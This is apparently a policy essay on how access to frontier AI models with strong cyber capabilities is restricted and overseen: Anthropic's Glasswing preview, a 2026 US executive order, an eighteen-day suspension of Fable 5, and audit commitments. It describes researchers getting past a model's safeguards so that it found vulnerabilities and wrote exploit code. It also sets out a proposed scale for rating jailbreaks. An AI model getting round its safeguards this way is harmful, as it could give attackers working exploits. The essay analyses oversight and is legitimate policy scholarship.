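Anthropic responds to complaints about favouritism by arguing that repairs to widely used software protect people who never had access to the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. It built an attack that would let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website, so that a fake site would look genuine. The flaw has now been patched, and a shopkeeper in a country with no Glasswing partners is safer once the update reaches their phone or card reader.

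The benefit comes only when people make and install the repairs. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November still had no known patch. Publishing a patch can even increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from the patch what to look for.

More importantly, the reply covers users' safety but not competition, which is part of the complaint. A small firewall company that builds wolfSSL into its product benefits from the repair, but it still has to compete with a partner that has used Mythos Preview to check the rest of its own code. Both sides can be right, because early access may make the public safer while also concentrating the security business in fewer companies.

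Sharing what partners learn would reduce this conflict. Cisco, for example, published its specification for a system that evaluates security findings. As with the crowdfunding platforms, companies that were never admitted can copy an early participant's solution. Anthropic's own toolkit spreads less widely because customers must qualify for it and request it.

### A comparison that could identify the effect

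Comparing Glasswing's early and later groups would reveal little about the effect of access, because the groups came largely from different industries. It would mean comparing water utilities with cloud companies. A fairer test would be to admit similar applicants at different dates, in random order.

Suppose 400 eligible organisations apply for the same tier. The developer pairs organisations of similar size, industry and record of fixing flaws, then tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair gets access in January and which waits until April. This avoids the problem with the fintech studies because neither the developer's preferences nor the applicants' plans determine who goes first. If 45% of the January group fixed most of their serious flaws within a month, against 30% of the April group, the difference would probably not be due to chance. A gap of five percentage points would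 be inconclusive, since the margin of error would be about nine points.

Comparing the same groups over time would also show whether a head start lasts. If the January group won more customers at first but the April group caught up within a few months, the advantage of early access was temporary. A gap that remained two years later would mean that even a three-month delay had entrenched the firms that went first.

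Measuring product improvement would require giving some new customers the original version and others the version the developer revised after the preview. To isolate the effect of approval as a signal to clients, the developer could let half of the newly approved firms announce their approval at once, ask the rest to wait three months, and then count how many clients each group gained.

Benefits to outsiders complicate all these tests. If the January group repairs a shared library, the April group becomes safer too, so the difference between the groups understates the total benefit. Researchers could limit this problem by counting flaws in each organisation's own code separately from flaws in shared software.

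A regulator that scores sandbox applicants, as Spain's did, could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. Spain's 44 applicants are too few for this, but the EU's 27 member states could pool their results if they used similar scoring.

Making defenders wait can harm them, because an attacker might strike in February, before an organisation in the April group gets access. But some applicants already wait, because Anthropic has a queue for Red Team Access. The developer could admit urgent cases immediately and draw lots only among the rest.

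## Effects on later oversight

In April 2026 Anthropic alone chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By late June the US government was approving the users of new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 5 May | A US government testing centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The developers, with the government as a tester |
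| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced models | The developers, who may let the government help choose early users |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline | The government |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | The government and the developers together |
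| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic for Fable 5; Anthropic and the government for Mythos 5 |

### Did the Mythos preview bring the government in?

The May testing agreements might well have been signed without the Mythos preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models for national security risks. According to MeriTalk, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, about 20 months before the preview. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the May agreements as an expansion of earlier partnerships, on terms that reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the government's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and it is very unlikely to have done them all in the four weeks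 since the preview.

The link to the executive order is stronger. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that changed the mind of an administration wary of AI regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also treats the order as a response to Mythos and similar models. It cites reports that officials had been considering pre-release vetting since at least the spring, and that an early draft would have made it mandatory. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions ten weeks of work with officials as they developed the order's approach. Counting back from 30 June, that work began around 21 April, two weeks after the preview.

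Even so, officials were probably reacting more to what Mythos could do than to how Anthropic released it. They would have had at least as much reason to act if Anthropic had made the model generally available.

The restriction probably had more influence on the order's design. Like Glasswing, the order gives trusted partners early access so they can protect critical infrastructure, and Anthropic was working with officials at the time. But officials had other precedents to draw on. OpenAI was already vetting defenders before Glasswing began. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues also see continuity between the order and the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained from developers in 2023.

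### What the executive order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

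The 30 days of government access come before release to "other trusted partners", but several news reports implied that they come before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes companies sharing models with the government "before they are released to the public". Customers could therefore wait longer than 30 days. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and allowed the full 30 days, trusted partners could start on 31 March. If their preview lasted 13 days, as Google's did for Gemini 4 Carbon, the public would get the model on 13 April, 43 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, so the total could be much longer.

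The government's review window could also have been longer. A draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic offered its partners a successor to Mythos Preview after two months, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model stayed at the frontier.

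Other parts of the order address problems that Glasswing exposed. One agency must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse in which companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and distribute patches. This could spare open-source maintainers some duplicate reports. But the order directs officials to look for grant money for detecting vulnerabilities, although Glasswing revealed a shortage of people to fix them.

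A developer has little recourse if it disagrees with the NSA. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, points out that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. A designation would be hard to challenge because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the threshold. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

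Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text rules this out by stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This disclaimer does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used one of those powers to stop the distribution of a model already on sale.

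### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

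The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

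Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials feared people could bypass the safeguards. A good argument for acting quickly is that the government can reverse a suspension, as it soon did, but cannot undo an attack on a power grid. A week before releasing Fable, Anthropic had also warned that no developer had adequate safeguards for such a model. If a fairly ordinary prompt could bypass the new safeguards, officials had reason to worry about what a determined attacker might achieve.

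Anthropic's reply depends on its reason for making the safeguards so strict, which was to create a safety margin around dangerous requests by also blocking many that are probably harmless. A minor bypass lets a user get answers to some of the probably harmless requests, but not to the dangerous ones. On this view, the Amazon report showed that people could get Fable to do routine security work it was supposed to refuse, which is far short of obtaining Mythos's most dangerous skills.

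This is convincing if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic describes. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of their view. The directive gave no specifics about the government's concern, and Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' cases fairly.

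On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". According to Fortune (2026), these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and the arrangement mirrored Anthropic's own earlier strategy. About 200 organisations, some of them foreign, had been in Glasswing at the start of June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, but Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining partners in the US and abroad.

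By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it flagged harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The classifier works the same way whatever a user's nationality, so either the bypass was the government's main concern, or Anthropic gave other assurances that neither side has published.

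Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any preclearance requirement. Axios describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it argues that the government should do so under a law with a transparent process based on technical evidence.

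### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common way of judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
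- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the third, since the prompts seem to have been simple. The proposal does not yet explain how to combine the scores, so two officials could both use it and still disagree about whether to suspend a model. The same jailbreak would also score lower on the first criterion as freely available models improve, even if it would help an attacker just as much. That is reasonable for deciding whether one company should withdraw its product, but the score would not show officials that the general level of danger was rising.

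### Government-approved users for GPT-5.6

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved organisations on the day Mythos 5 began its return. The Next Web (2026) calls this the first time a US company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, and cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI describes the government's role more mildly, saying that it limited the preview at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It does not say that officials could reject anyone.

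The government's request is a documented cause of the small preview. The action against Anthropic may also have contributed. Wingrove and Metz report that it was felt across the industry, and OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products overnight. The executive order is a weaker explanation, because the agencies carrying it out still had five weeks to finish the benchmark and the framework. Officials were helping to choose trusted partners before they had agreed on a procedure.

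OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks and a repeatable process for later models. The company has a commercial interest in releasing quickly, but its point about defenders is good. A list of 20 leaves out nearly every hospital and utility, whereas OpenAI's own programme admits anyone who passes its checks. OpenAI said the preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards interrupt ordinary work, but such a small group is a poor test of that.

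Government involvement in choosing partners also raises a concern about favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that it could let the government use access against companies it is in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

The events of June are weak evidence of such abuse, because the government lifted its controls on Anthropic within three weeks and also restricted OpenAI, which was not part of that dispute. Published criteria for selecting partners would make abuse easier to detect, but the government had not published any.

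### An unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin using the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

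Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays leaked details from an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and covers only closed ones. Government reviewers would examine each model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it during the 30 days. If this is accurate, participating would not only delay a developer's launch but also deprive its engineers of much of a month's work with their best model. The exemption also leaves out the models for which an early review could matter most, because their release is irreversible.

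More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this entrenches the biggest companies. If open-source models are exempt, not seeing the rules hurts their developers less than it hurts a small company with a closed model, which may have to plan a launch around a review whose terms its larger competitors already know.

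The government made a further disclosure of 132 pages in mid-September, after the advocacy group Protect Democracy had requested the records and sued for them. Marcus (2026) calls the release only "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark tasks secret. A published test would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't explain why the rest of the procedure is secret, including how officials choose partners, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can ask for reconsideration. The government could publish these rules without revealing any test questions.

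### The September Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, took a different approach. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system.

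The Accord's commitments cover how companies supervise themselves, so they complement the executive order's framework, which covers who gets a model first. They also apply after release, which matters because a review that ends before launch could miss a bypass like the one Amazon reported in Fable. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

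The Accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears there in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
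| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask each company on 1 January to name its auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to check because the companies have no deadline for completing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could hire auditors in December and get reports that can't be compared.

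Auditors also have to work with immature methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says that test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that broader evaluations, such as tests of several AI agents working together, have more sources of variation and are therefore less accurate. Auditors cannot yet certify that a model is safe, though they can confirm that a company ran its tests and fixed the problems it found.

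### Why lawyers doubt that the scheme will stay voluntary

Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, expect a developer that stays out of the executive order's framework to face disadvantages. It might struggle to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programmes or become a trusted partner for other developers' models. The lawyers quoted by Mondaq add the risks of national security scrutiny and reputational damage, and suggest that participation may prove close to "de facto mandatory".

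Ropes & Gray describes another way a voluntary scheme can become an expectation. If most developers submit their models for review, the practice may become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. Suppose a developer skips the review and criminals later use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful company would have submitted its model as its competitors did, so skipping the review could be expensive for the developer even though the order did not require it.

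Events since June support these doubts to some extent. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, summarising a Politico report, says that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

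However, these companies may have had their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic wants its rivals to face the same rules and offered the government early access without being forced to. A refusal would be a better test of whether the scheme is voluntary. If a developer launched a covered frontier model without a review and the government did nothing, that would show that it is. If the government issued an export control directive within days, few other developers would refuse. But developers that have seen what happened to Fable may never refuse a review in the first place.

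### What officials learn from direct contact

Early access gives officials knowledge that they could not get from a finished product. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model can do in cases where the public version would refuse. Specialists from across the government can take part in these evaluations, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Regulatory sandboxes give officials similar contact with products in use, and Spain's officials used their sandbox experience to write public guidelines.

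CAISI's more than 40 evaluations gave it many chances to learn, but the number doesn't show what it learned or whether any result changed a decision. The guidelines from the Spanish pilot are better evidence, because companies outside the pilot can read and use them. CAISI's announcement lists no comparable product, although secrecy is easier to justify for tests of cyberattack skills than for advice on how to comply with a law.

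The suspension of Fable 5 is the best-documented case of officials changing their minds. They imposed controls because of a reported bypass, reviewed the evidence with Anthropic and its partners for two weeks, then lifted the controls. This is consistent with officials learning from contact, but Anthropic also added a new classifier in the meantime. The government may have lifted the controls because it decided the original bypass was minor, or because Anthropic had made the change it wanted.

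The episode also shows a limit to such learning. The US government took part in adversarial testing of Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet three days after launch it treated one bypass as grounds for a suspension. Perhaps the officials who tested the model were not the ones who made that decision. A government that wants to benefit from early testing has to get the results to the officials who decide on intervention, and agree on what kind of finding would justify it, before a crisis.

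### How officials come to depend on developers

The same contact can weaken oversight through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator that relies on companies for access, staff or expertise may hesitate to anger them or start to see problems as they do.

This kind of dependence is easy to find in frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied some of the strongest independent evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, but it tests unreleased models only because developers let it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that trusted relationships made the work possible. In September he acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A British law could not easily solve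 this, because the developers are American and their own government wanted access first.

In the United States, Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, provide significant computing power for government testing and research, and contribute evaluations and tools that officials can apply to the whole industry. This should help evaluators learn faster, but Anthropic would also be supplying some of the tests, computing power to run them and some of the people who explain the results. Its competitors might reasonably object to being graded with Anthropic's tools, which are likely to be best at finding problems Anthropic already knows about.

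NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between private evaluators and the developers, along with potential conflicts of interest. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. A common fund could reduce this pressure if the companies paid into it and an independent body assigned the auditors.

None of this proves capture, which would require evidence that officials were more lenient because they depended on a company. In the clearest decision on record, the government took Anthropic's newest models away from every customer, even though the company had worked with it on testing for nearly two years and had spent weeks helping it develop the executive order. The UK institute was not obviously lenient either, given its progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable.

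Regulatory capture by the industry's largest companies as a group is harder to rule out. These companies saw the framework while smaller developers did not, and some of them are drafting the scale that officials may use to judge jailbreaks. Even strict rules could favour the companies that helped to write them. For example, a review that takes 30 days and needs staff with security clearances is a nuisance for Google but could be a serious obstacle for a company with 50 employees and one model.

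Outsiders could look for signs of capture if governments published testing figures such as how many models each developer submitted, how often evaluators recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, how often the developer complied, and how much money, computing power and staff time it had contributed. If developers that contributed more received fewer recommendations for models of similar capability, someone independent should find out why. There are too few frontier developers for the figures to prove or rule out capture, but they would give legislators and journalists a basis for questions.
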